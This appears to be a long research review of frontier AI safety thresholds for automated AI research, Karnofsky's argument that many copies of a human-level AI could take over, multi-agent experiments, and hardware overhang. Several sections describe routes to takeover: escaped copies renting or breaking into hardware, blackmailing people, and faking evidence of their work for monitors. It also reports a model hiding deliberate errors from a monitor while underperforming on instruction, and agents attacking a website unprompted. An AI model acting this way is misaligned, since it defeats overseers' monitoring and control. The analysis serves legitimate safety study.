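The condition about severe risks may make little practical difference, because a system that could build frontier models unaided could presumably build dangerous ones. But it shows that Amazon treats automated research as a route to harms it already tracks. If AI research sped up so much that governments and safety researchers couldn't keep up, it still wouldn't meet the definition unless AI could also replace the people doing the research.

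In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) published Amazon's first full evaluation against these thresholds. They tested Nova Premier, then the company's most capable multimodal model. On automated research, they assessed whether it could propose research strategies or ideas that might speed up its own development, and whether it could independently do machine learning research relevant to weapons or hacking. METR reviewed these findings. Amazon's team concluded that the model was more capable than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but still within the threshold and safe to release. A model over the threshold would have needed extra safeguards or a pause in deployment.

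A model that has good research ideas may still be unable to carry them out. In the same evaluation's hacking tests, Nova Premier did better than Nova Pro on questions about computer security, but no better on 40 practical challenges. In one challenge, Nova Premier recognised a memory flaw and correctly described the kind of attack that would exploit it, but stalled before producing working code. Krishna and colleagues attribute some of these failures to safety training and content filters rather than lack of skill. This makes the results harder to interpret, because someone who stole the weights could remove such filters.

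AI systems have become much better at completing long technical tasks since this evaluation, so a pass in 2025 is weak evidence of how a newer Amazon model would do.

### A common threshold for all developers

Each company words its threshold differently, so outsiders cannot easily compare them, and a company that adopts a lenient one puts pressure on the others to follow. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common minimum standards that companies could make stricter but not looser. Under the minimum for automated research, a model would reach the threshold if it sped up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months.

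The method has three steps. Evaluators first measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic based its own. They then fix a baseline from a set period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. The period has to stay fixed, because if the baseline kept moving, a steady acceleration would raise the trend along with it and never appear as a break. Finally, they compare a company's newest leading model with its most recent one from at least three months earlier:

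rate = (new score − old score) ÷ time between the two releases.

The company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times the baseline.

Anterola and colleagues try the method on Claude Mythos Preview, using the scores that Anthropic published in April 2026:

| Comparison | Points gained | Days | Points a year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (baseline) | 16 | 357 | 16.4 | 1 |
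| Claude Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |

The middle row is the relevant one because Opus 4.6 was only two months old. Mythos Preview scored 161 and would have needed about 175 to cross the threshold.

A rate based on two models is easy to calculate but not very reliable. The same calculation would have put Anthropic past a twofold threshold in April, when the company said AI was well short of doubling its pace. METR's later estimate, fitted to many models, was 1.9. The method also depends on release dates, which a company controls. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview two months later, the multiple would have fallen from 2.7 to about 1.8 with no change in the research behind it. The proposal acknowledges this problem and suggests that outside auditors may need to see models before release. The pause in general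 releases that Anthropic announced in November 2026 makes the problem more pressing, because a company that holds back models would appear to be slowing down.

#### Where the factor of five comes from

The factor of five is the pace in OpenAI's lagging indicator. To show that it is compatible with Anthropic's twofold threshold, Anterola and colleagues compare how much extra progress each one allows:

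extra progress = (pace − 1) × time.

Progress at twice the normal pace for 12 months gives 12 extra months of progress, as does progress at five times the normal pace for three months. The paper uses OpenAI's version as the common minimum because it takes a more capable model to meet it, so every company should be able to accept it. Google's acceleration level is also compatible, since "substantially" could mean almost anything.

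But the two thresholds match only at those exact values. A developer that worked at four times the normal pace for a year would gain 36 extra months of progress without ever reaching the common minimum. The thresholds also match only if OpenAI's "several months" means three. If it means seven, OpenAI's indicator allows more than twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's.

The proposal therefore secures agreement by adopting the most lenient of the existing thresholds. This common minimum would have given no warning at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when the company decided that it had met its own threshold. Any warning would also come late, because the gain it measures took place before the newest model was available to help with research. Anterola and colleagues count this delay in the proposal's favour, since progress after a crossing will probably be faster still and no company could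 call the trigger premature.

#### Why there is no model of harm

For hacking, Anterola and colleagues start from expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and adjust for how widely the model is available. Suppose that without AI there are 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success causes $5 million in damage, for a total of $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $225 million, which is $125 million more because of AI.

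Evaluators can check at least some of these quantities. Estimates of worldwide damage from cybercrime center on about $500 billion a year, and evaluators can run models on a simulated company network and count how many of 32 steps they complete. The team still describes its own detailed figures as illustrative. It found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biological weapons, where sophisticated modern attacks have almost never succeeded.

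The same approach fails for automated research. Nothing like it has happened before, so there is no record from which to estimate frequencies or damage. There is also no particular type of attack to model, because faster research could increase the risks from hacking, weapons, concentration of power and loss of control together. This leaves the formula with no sensible entry for "attempts" or "successes". The proposal therefore uses the rate of progress as a substitute for harm.

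That is a reasonable choice, but the number comes from what companies have already accepted. Nobody has shown that a fivefold pace is tolerable until it triggers the threshold, or that a threefold pace is safe.

A threshold based on the rate of progress could help detect dangers other than self-improvement. The proposed wording requires a model to have caused the acceleration, which Anterola and colleagues suggest checking by looking for a jump in computing power or in benchmarks of AI research skill. But they add that faster progress could justify extra safety measures whatever its cause, because other risks grow with it. If regulators dropped the condition about cause, a sudden gain from a technique that human researchers had found would also trigger the threshold. The threshold would still miss a dangerous system that arrived at the normal pace.

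### What OpenAI's compliance framework covers

Some safety frameworks now serve as legal compliance documents. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, according to Anterola and colleagues. Both laws define these as risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with SB 53 and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers the most capable models under the EU AI Act. According to the GovAI post, Anthropic has also published a separate compliance framework, while Google appears to rely on its existing one.

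The legal bar for harm is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the compliance framework does not set earlier thresholds for hacking as a result. The top two of its three hacking tiers largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's wording for High and Critical. The legal definition also refers to harm from a single incident, which fits an attack better than a change in the pace of research. For example, if automated research halved the time governments had to prepare for new weapons, it would be hard to identify a single incident behind the harm.

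OpenAI lists four categories of risk in its compliance framework: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Automated research is not one of them, and self-improvement appears only as a possible source of loss of control, alongside misalignment and deception. The framework omits both the fivefold pace and the promise to halt development at the Critical threshold. Instead, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

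Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It includes a model evading its developer's or user's controls, and acting on its own in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. On a plain reading, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a loss of control, since nobody had told the models to do it, but nothing in the published account suggests harm on the scale of the legal definition.

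OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers, which combine general ability with stealth. At the second tier, a model has roughly the impact of an expert carrying out complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade many forms of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning. At the third tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

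The tiers would apply to a dangerous system that had not sped up research, while OpenAI's self-improvement category would not. The second tier is not far off. In the two tests where OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model hid most of its deliberate errors from a monitor. This comes close to the tier's description of stealth, although the tier requires a "variety of evaluation methods" and these were only two tests in which the model was underperforming on instruction. However, each tier requires both stealth and ability, so a very stealthy model with less than expert ability would remain in the first tier.

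OpenAI's compliance framework is narrowest on internal use. It applies to released models, but to models used inside the company only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model evades oversight. A model that tripled the speed of OpenAI's research while obeying every control would not be covered until its release. Developers can use a model for research long before they release it, so an acceleration could be well under way before the framework applied to the model responsible. Google's voluntary framework is broader here, since it treats automating research as a high-risk use in itself.

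## Takeover by very many copies of a human-level system

An AI system might not need to be smarter than people to take over if there were enough copies of it. Training a model is expensive and takes a great many computers, but the finished model is a file that the developer can then copy onto all of them. Holden Karnofsky made this argument in a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*.

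### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky considers whether AI systems would win if they wanted to take over and coordinated with one another. He does not try to show that they would want to. By winning, he means being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes the systems can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more.

He takes his numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors", which estimates how much computing power it would take to train and to run a system that could transform the economy. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power that went into training would then pay for

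10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of running time, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs assume that such a system arrives around 2036, which is early by the standards of Cotra's report. The running cost is a tenth of her central estimate. The training cost is ten times her central estimate of what developers could afford by 2036, and is at about the 30th percentile of the training requirements estimated by one of her methods. Karnofsky says that using her central estimates for everything would give even more copies, because training would then cost more relative to running. But the number of copies is a ratio of two very uncertain numbers, and changing only the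 running cost to its central value would reduce it from 300 million to 30 million.

The copies would then multiply. Each could do the work of a well-paid engineer or trader, so they could earn money and rent more hardware to run more copies. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions. They might also find ways to run more copies on the same chips, but his argument does not depend on this.

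The copies would find it harder to gain control than to grow in number, because people could switch off their servers. Karnofsky argues that they would need at least one "AI headquarters", a place where they could run safely, make plans and build equipment. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people to rent property for them. Or they might stay on a company's servers and fake evidence that they were doing their assigned work. From either base, they could recruit more allies, break into computer systems around the world and develop weapons. He expects they would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people planning a revolution often do.

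He also considers a world in which people cautiously run only a few human-level systems. He doesn't think it would be much safer, because the unused computers would be "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman. An escaped system could rent or break into some of them, and would have little competition for the rest.

### Estimating the number of copies

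The design of today's language models allows a more direct estimate than Cotra's. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of training text. Two of these are used to predict the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Running the trained model takes only the two used for prediction.

Suppose a model has *N* parameters and trains on *D* tokens in *T* seconds. Its computers must perform 6*ND*/*T* operations a second. A copy that writes *s* tokens a second needs 2*Ns*. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of copies that the training computers could run at once:

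copies = 3*D* ÷ (*T* × *s*).

The number of copies doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model takes more computing power to run but also needs more computers to train in the same time. With illustrative round numbers of 30 trillion training tokens, 100 days of training (8.64 million seconds) and 50 tokens a second per copy, the result is about 208,000 copies.

That is about 57,000 copy-years of running time, less than 1/5,000 of Karnofsky's figure. Almost all of the difference comes from how much training he assumed. At 50 tokens a second, his ratio would require a model to train on about 170 quadrillion tokens.

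Several things could change the estimate:

- **Memory.** The formula assumes that chips work as efficiently when running a model as when training it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* treats the time to serve a model as the longer of two times, one for doing the arithmetic and one for moving data out of memory. Moving data is often slower when a model writes long texts, because the chip has to fetch the parameters and the copy's record of the conversation for each new token. If chips reached 40% of their theoretical speed in training but only 10% in running, 208,000 copies would become 52,000.
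- **Reinforcement learning.** Here the model writes its own attempts at tasks and learns from the results. On a simple accounting, each token costs 2 operations per parameter to write and 6 to learn from. Adding 30 trillion such tokens would raise the estimate to about 486,000 copies if the developer used more chips to finish in the same 100 days. If it used the same chips for longer, the number of copies would not change.
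- **Reasoning length.** A copy that thinks at length before acting does less work per hour. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, 208,000 copies working around the clock would do the work of between 110,000 and 1.1 million people.

Reasoning length could matter most at the start, because the first system to match the best human experts may need to reason for a very long time to do so. If it needed a hundred times as many tokens per task, the same computers would do the work of about 1,100 to 11,000 experts, which would be a formidable number for a research department but very few for an army.

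#### Whole fleets

A developer's chip fleet is much larger than the part it uses for one training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the fleets of five developers at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can theoretically perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs between 100 and 600 billion operations per token. At 600 billion, an H100 running at 10% of its theoretical speed could run 6.6 copies of GPT-5, each producing 50 tokens a second.

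| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | Possible copies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 11.5 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 10.4 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 7.9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 6.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 4.1 million |

These figures assume that each developer stops everything else and that a human-level system costs no more per token than GPT-5. If it cost ten times as much, OpenAI's number would fall to about 1.2 million. Epoch AI arrived at a similar figure by counting work done. It estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks its models could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

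Actual use is already on this scale. Google's models processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers in October 2026, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). A year earlier, Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) put the figure at 7 billion. If the models wrote all of these tokens, at 50 a second per copy, the 2026 traffic would correspond to 10.7 million copies running at once. The true number is probably lower, because the count may well include text that the models read, and they read much faster than they write.

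OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it kept growing at that pace and each copy needed the same amount of computing power, OpenAI could run 300 million copies before mid-2028. Others expect fewer copies, each working much faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes a system for which the resources used in training could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and says this matches the computing clusters projected for about 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power.

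So the computers used for a single training run today could run far fewer copies than Karnofsky estimated, but after a few more years of growth, a developer's whole fleet could run that many. His argument also depends on the copies being able to act together.

### Whether the copies would cooperate

Copies of one model have the same parameters, and therefore whatever goals training gave them, so they might agree more easily than human strangers would. But a copy's behaviour also depends on its instructions and on what it has read. Copies working for rival companies have different instructions, and models from different developers may not share goals at all.

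For this reason, some people expect competing AI systems to keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among AI systems would not protect people if those systems preferred to work with each other. In that case, only their combined strength relative to humans would matter. That is true, but his reply depends on the AI systems cooperating, which the critics doubt.

Conspirators also need to find one another and identify informers. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could open email accounts and write to each other. Their overseers could read those emails, or write to a copy while posing as a fellow conspirator. More reliable ways to identify allies, such as inspecting another system's internal workings, would be just as useful to the overseers.

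Identical copies may not need to communicate much, because each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself. This similarity also helps the developer, who can repeatedly give one copy a staged opportunity to rebel. What that copy does is good evidence of what the rest would do. The copies' best defence would be to recognise the test, which current models can sometimes do.

#### Experiments with teams of agents

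Researchers have begun to test how groups of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using software tools) behave. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams achieved more of the business goals but complied less with their developer's ethical standards. Agents working on one part of a problem tended to overlook constraints that applied to the whole problem.

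*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause. In one of its tasks, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to weigh patients' lives against savings. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a program that treated only 27 patients, all of them with sepsis, would have cost $1,445 per patient.

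In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager divided it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 but only about 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

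Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it was missing patients, or to fix it if they noticed. Across the five models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team's. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. This explanation fitted the news task less well. All the models were Anthropic's, so the pattern may differ in other companies' models.

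Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole project and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file.

In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), the agents had less in common because each served a different user. In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all of their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams with a separate agent for each user achieved 30% if the agents could send messages and 7% if they could not. Many agents did nothing, and as teams grew from 4 to 16, the share that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

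Identical copies can also interfere with each other because they think alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services that could together complete eight requests. They left capacity unused even when all the agents had seen the same record of what had worked. Giving each agent a different number, instead of giving all nine the same one, reduced the loss. With two of the models, the agents still chose each service about as often overall, but they no longer all chose the same one at the same time.

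None of these agents was trying to seize power, so the experiments bear on Karnofsky's argument only indirectly. They offer some reassurance, because a takeover would require the copies to work together on a large project nobody had assigned them, and current agents often neglect whatever lies outside their own task. But they also show that a group of agents can cause harm without conspiring, if each one leaves a problem to the others.

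But the reassurance may not last, because the failures were easy to correct. In Paliskara and colleagues' shared-budget setting, adding a team lead improved the results at every team size. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent, though teams of sixteen still did not. In another setting, a clinic's appointment system, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. Paliskara and colleagues also note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If one copy took charge of a hostile group, it could organise the others in the same way.

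### Who controls the computers

Nearly all of the copies in these estimates would run on hardware that developers can switch off. An escaped system would start with far less hardware. At 6.6 copies per H100, a million copies would need about 150,000 chips. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $2.7 billion a year, and a new customer spending that much would attract attention. Ten thousand copies would need only 1,500 chips, at $27 million a year, and a customer of that size would look like an ordinary start-up.

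A small group of copies could grow if its members earned more than they cost to run. On the same assumptions, a copy costs about 30 cents an hour to run, so almost any paid work would cover its costs. But if developers sell the labour of similar copies, competition will push the price of that work towards 30 cents an hour. Escaped copies would therefore grow fastest in Karnofsky's cautious world, where human-level labour is still scarce. They might still find hardware to rent or break into, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories.

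Copies that stayed where they were would have much more computing power but would have to work under supervision, which makes Karnofsky's idea of faked evidence relevant. Monitoring every use of a model as an agent, as OpenAI does with Astra, requires AI systems to do most of the watching, and those systems may be copies or close relatives of the model under suspicion. In Karnofsky's scenario, most of the systems people turn to for help are on the other side. A developer can reduce the risk by using an older or separately trained model as the monitor, although a less capable one may miss more.

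The developers' control of the hardware is therefore a real obstacle to takeover, but how much it helps depends on whether they know when to use it. Once hospitals, banks and power companies relied on the copies, switching off millions of them would also disrupt essential services.

### Dependence on human industry

A human-level system that wanted to survive could not begin by destroying civilisation, because people supply the electricity, spare parts and new chips that AI systems need. If an attack killed or scattered the people who run power stations, electricity grids could fail within days or weeks, and most of the copies would stop running.

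If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization* argues that AI could use human infrastructure until it had built its own. It could take control of machines that people had already made, and use existing robots to build better robot factories. However, the page is about superintelligence, and human-level copies would be slower at every step.

Human-level copies could instead take over while people keep working. Karnofsky's definition of defeat allows for this because it includes enslavement. Dictators have seized countries without building any new industry, because other people kept the trains and power stations running. AI systems that controlled enough money, weapons and officials could do the same. This would be more like a coup than a war, and it would take time and many human accomplices, any of whom might reveal the plan.

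A more extreme reply is that even a few machines could eventually rebuild an economy alone. A human-level system running on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two remote-controlled robots, could salvage more chips, panels and parts from a deserted city. Chips and panels can last for decades, and with no people left, the system could work slowly. Sceptics answer that robots break down, and that even a primitive self-sustaining economy would need many thousands of them to mine, drive, repair and manufacture.

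The two sides disagree about how many capable robots would exist when the attack begins, and the sceptics seem right for now. Human-level copies could not quickly exterminate people and survive, which rules out the most abrupt version of Karnofsky's scenario and gives people more time to respond to the other versions. This protection will weaken as companies automate mines, factories and power stations for ordinary commercial reasons.

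### Whether people would notice in time

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people can start fighting very quickly once they see that others will join them. AI systems that behaved well until that point would give little evidence of their intentions.

The comparison has weaknesses. In a civil war, many people stand to gain from each side's victory, whereas almost nobody would gain from an AI takeover, so people would have more reason to unite against it. Waiting is also risky for the AIs, because developers retire old models and train new ones, which may have different goals and could expose the plot. A hidden group therefore has reason to act early, while it is still weak, and a failed attempt would give people a very clear warning.

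People noticed some failures in 2026, though not always quickly. OpenAI's models reportedly operated on their own for days during the July attack on Hugging Face. Paliskara and colleagues cite news reports that OpenAI agents also hijacked a German wiki in the spring. The public did not learn of it until September. These agents seem to have made little effort to hide for long, and a group that tried to stay hidden would be harder to find.

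A developer that notices an early warning also may not stop. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its training and then resumed with stricter controls. That may have been proportionate to the harm, but it suggests that a developer would treat such a warning as a security problem to fix, and carry on.

### What became of self-replication thresholds

The first safety frameworks tracked whether a system could copy itself and keep the copies running, which is the ability it would need most if it escaped. All three leading developers have since removed this ability as a separate threshold.

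| Developer | Early threshold | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2023) | Early signs of self-replication, shown by success on half of a set of test tasks | A checkpoint for further testing from October 2024 |
| OpenAI (2023) | Surviving and replicating outside the company with minimal human instruction, one route to the Critical level of "model autonomy" | A research topic without firm thresholds from April 2025 |
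| Google DeepMind (2024) | Acquiring resources and using them to run additional copies on rented hardware ("autonomy level 1") | Absent from the framework since 2025 |

Anthropic's original threshold required stronger safeguards as soon as a model crossed it. Anthropic later replaced it with a checkpoint that required only more testing and faster preparation. This change came when Anthropic began focusing on automated research, which might create new risks faster than the company could evaluate them.

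OpenAI's reason was that self-replication did not yet meet its criteria for a tracked category, which include that the harm be plausible, measurable and severe. OpenAI also defined the topic narrowly, leaving out replication that relies on abilities it tracks elsewhere, so a model that broke into other people's servers to copy itself would come under cybersecurity. This is a reasonable way to avoid counting the same danger twice, but it means nobody assesses the whole sequence of escaping, paying for hardware and staying hidden.

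Google DeepMind replaced its autonomy level with levels for deceptive reasoning, and then in 2026 with the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. The newer levels concern whether a model can evade its overseers, which copies inside a company would have to do. They are less informative about how well a model would operate outside the company.

A good argument for the change is that self-replication thresholds fit Karnofsky's cautious world, in which one system escapes and multiplies, but not his main scenario. In that scenario, the developer makes millions of copies because customers pay for them or for its own research. A model that could not set up a single server would stay below a self-replication threshold even if the developer were already running ten million copies of it.

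But the old threshold also had practical advantages over the ones that replaced it. An evaluator can give a model a small budget, a cloud account and a harmless set of weights, and see whether it can start a copy and pay for the hosting. The test takes days, requires no estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, and shows whether switching off the developer's servers would be enough to stop the model.

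Neither the old thresholds nor their replacements account for the number of copies running. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes sabotage comes closest, because it depends on how heavily people rely on the company's systems and what those systems can access. A developer could fairly easily add the number of copies to that assessment, since it already records how much computing power each model uses.

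## Sudden gains from unused hardware and unused model ability

Estimates of how many copies of a model a developer could run treat each copy's computing needs and abilities as fixed. Either could change abruptly without any AI system improving itself. Researchers might find an algorithm that gets far more work out of the chips already in data centres, or people might find a better way to use an already trained model and get results that no test had shown.

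### Hardware waiting for an algorithm

A hardware overhang exists when there are enough computers to run a powerful AI system before anyone has the algorithm to use them well. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon imagined computing power growing for years while the software for general intelligence remained unsolved. Once someone solved it, copies of the AI could spread across all the cheap hardware and soon outnumber people. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if the software arrives last, one human-level system can become a huge population of very fast copies almost at once, because nobody has to build more hardware first.

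The computers used for one large training run today could run roughly 200,000 copies of the finished model. If a new algorithm cut the computing needed to run each copy to a tenth, the same machines could run 2 million copies as soon as the developer installed it. The developer could instead keep 200,000 copies and give each one ten times as much computing for every task.

The cost of running a model of a given quality already falls about threefold a year, according to an estimate that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes cites in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). At that pace, a tenfold fall takes about two years, which gives others time to make the same savings and adapt. Byrnes thinks most of the fall comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Distillation makes last year's abilities cheap but lowers the cost of the newest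 model much less. A true overhang would require the sudden arrival of an algorithm that improves the best systems.

The history of language models suggests that such a jump is possible. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The comparison uses the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much training compute the old design needs to match the new one. The Transformer's gain was about 6 at 10¹⁵ training operations and 28 at 10¹⁷. By extrapolation, it was about 91 at the scale researchers used when they introduced the Transformer in 2017.

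The longer an algorithm of this kind goes undiscovered while hardware grows, the bigger the jump when someone finds it. But Forethought points out that a bigger gain is easier to notice. If nobody had thought of the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have outperformed the LSTM a hundredfold. A very large overhang is therefore less likely, because researchers would probably stumble on the algorithm before the gap grew that wide.

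### Byrnes's "brain in a box in a basement"

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that the gap is already enormous. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise to superintelligence. In the traditional version, a small team with modest hardware finds a major software innovation, and its system then improves itself. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a similar description by the economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the idea. Byrnes keeps the small team and the innovation but doesn't think self-improvement is necessary.

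In the post, he assumes without argument that language models will never reach what he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), even with better training and software around them. His test for AGI is whether an AI could found a company and take it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help.

Byrnes's next premise is that a much better kind of learning algorithm exists, because the human brain runs one. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is made of roughly the same circuit repeated about 100 million times. The design must fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees split. Yet the same design has produced farming, science and spacecraft, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack.

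Byrnes also expects the new algorithm to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level system at human speed. Training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. OpenAI was training GPT-4 that year with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². Ten H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical 8-bit speed would finish in about a month, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $14,000. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train such a system, and the world already has enough chips to run an enormous number of copies.

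#### Why he expects so little research to be needed

Byrnes estimates that the new, brain-like kind of AI would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research to go from first seeming impressive to superintelligence. The AI 2027 scenario puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes attributes the difference to how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model imitates human text, so it becomes useful early but has trouble going beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, and would look useless for most of its development. Before it could impress anyone, it would need to master language and do intellectual work that language models can't do. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would let a system get that far but keep it from reaching superintelligence.

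Once the system reached human level, its developers could add more artificial neurons, speed it up, copy it and let the copies share what they learned. If they got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers for details of how brains work. Byrnes therefore puts the time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence at two years or less, and he doesn't rule out a single training run crossing that whole range. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, proposes a training method that would work this way. The network would perform poorly until near the end of training and then generalise very well. The method is only a proposal, but it shows why poor early performance might not be reassuring.

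A qualitative formula from Bostrom makes the role of self-improvement clearer:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. People who expect an intelligence explosion from language models think recalcitrance is high but automated researchers will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be low after the change of algorithm, so an ordinary human team would be enough to produce a rapid rise in capability. AI systems might take over the research near the end, but most of the rise would already have happened.

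This would leave very little to observe beforehand. Byrnes expects no public release before superintelligence and perhaps little internal use, because an engineer could do more by improving the model than by turning it into a product. Capability tests would also be less informative, since a system that learns continuously could fail a test and work out the answer later.

### The case for gradual progress

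Ryan Greenblatt argued in a comment on Byrnes's post that researchers will build weaker versions of any new kind of AI before the complete one. They could combine these with language models, which would make progress smoother. He also expects the early versions to be inefficient and to work first on very large clusters. He thinks someone with far more hardware will train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

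Greenblatt thinks AI with a simple core could still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but developing them took many years of research. Computers also took years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. He estimates that AlphaZero's methods would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled Go player to far beyond the best human. That gap is about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to 4 standard deviations. For AI at the level of top human experts, he expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more compute, so no small team could achieve it without much better algorithms.

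Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of separate innovations, perhaps 20, because natural selection works by small steps that each have to be useful. A team that had found only some of these might have an AI that was very expensive to run or no better than an unskilled worker, and would still have years of work ahead. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but a person copying a modern one piece by piece might find that nothing worked until the last piece was in place.

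Byrnes answers that partial versions don't count as impressive if language models can already do the same things. This is a good reply to the argument from evolution. It also implies that the better language models become, the longer a rival approach will look pointless, and the closer it will be to superintelligence when it first stands out. But better language models would also make the world less like the "utterly unprepared" one he describes.

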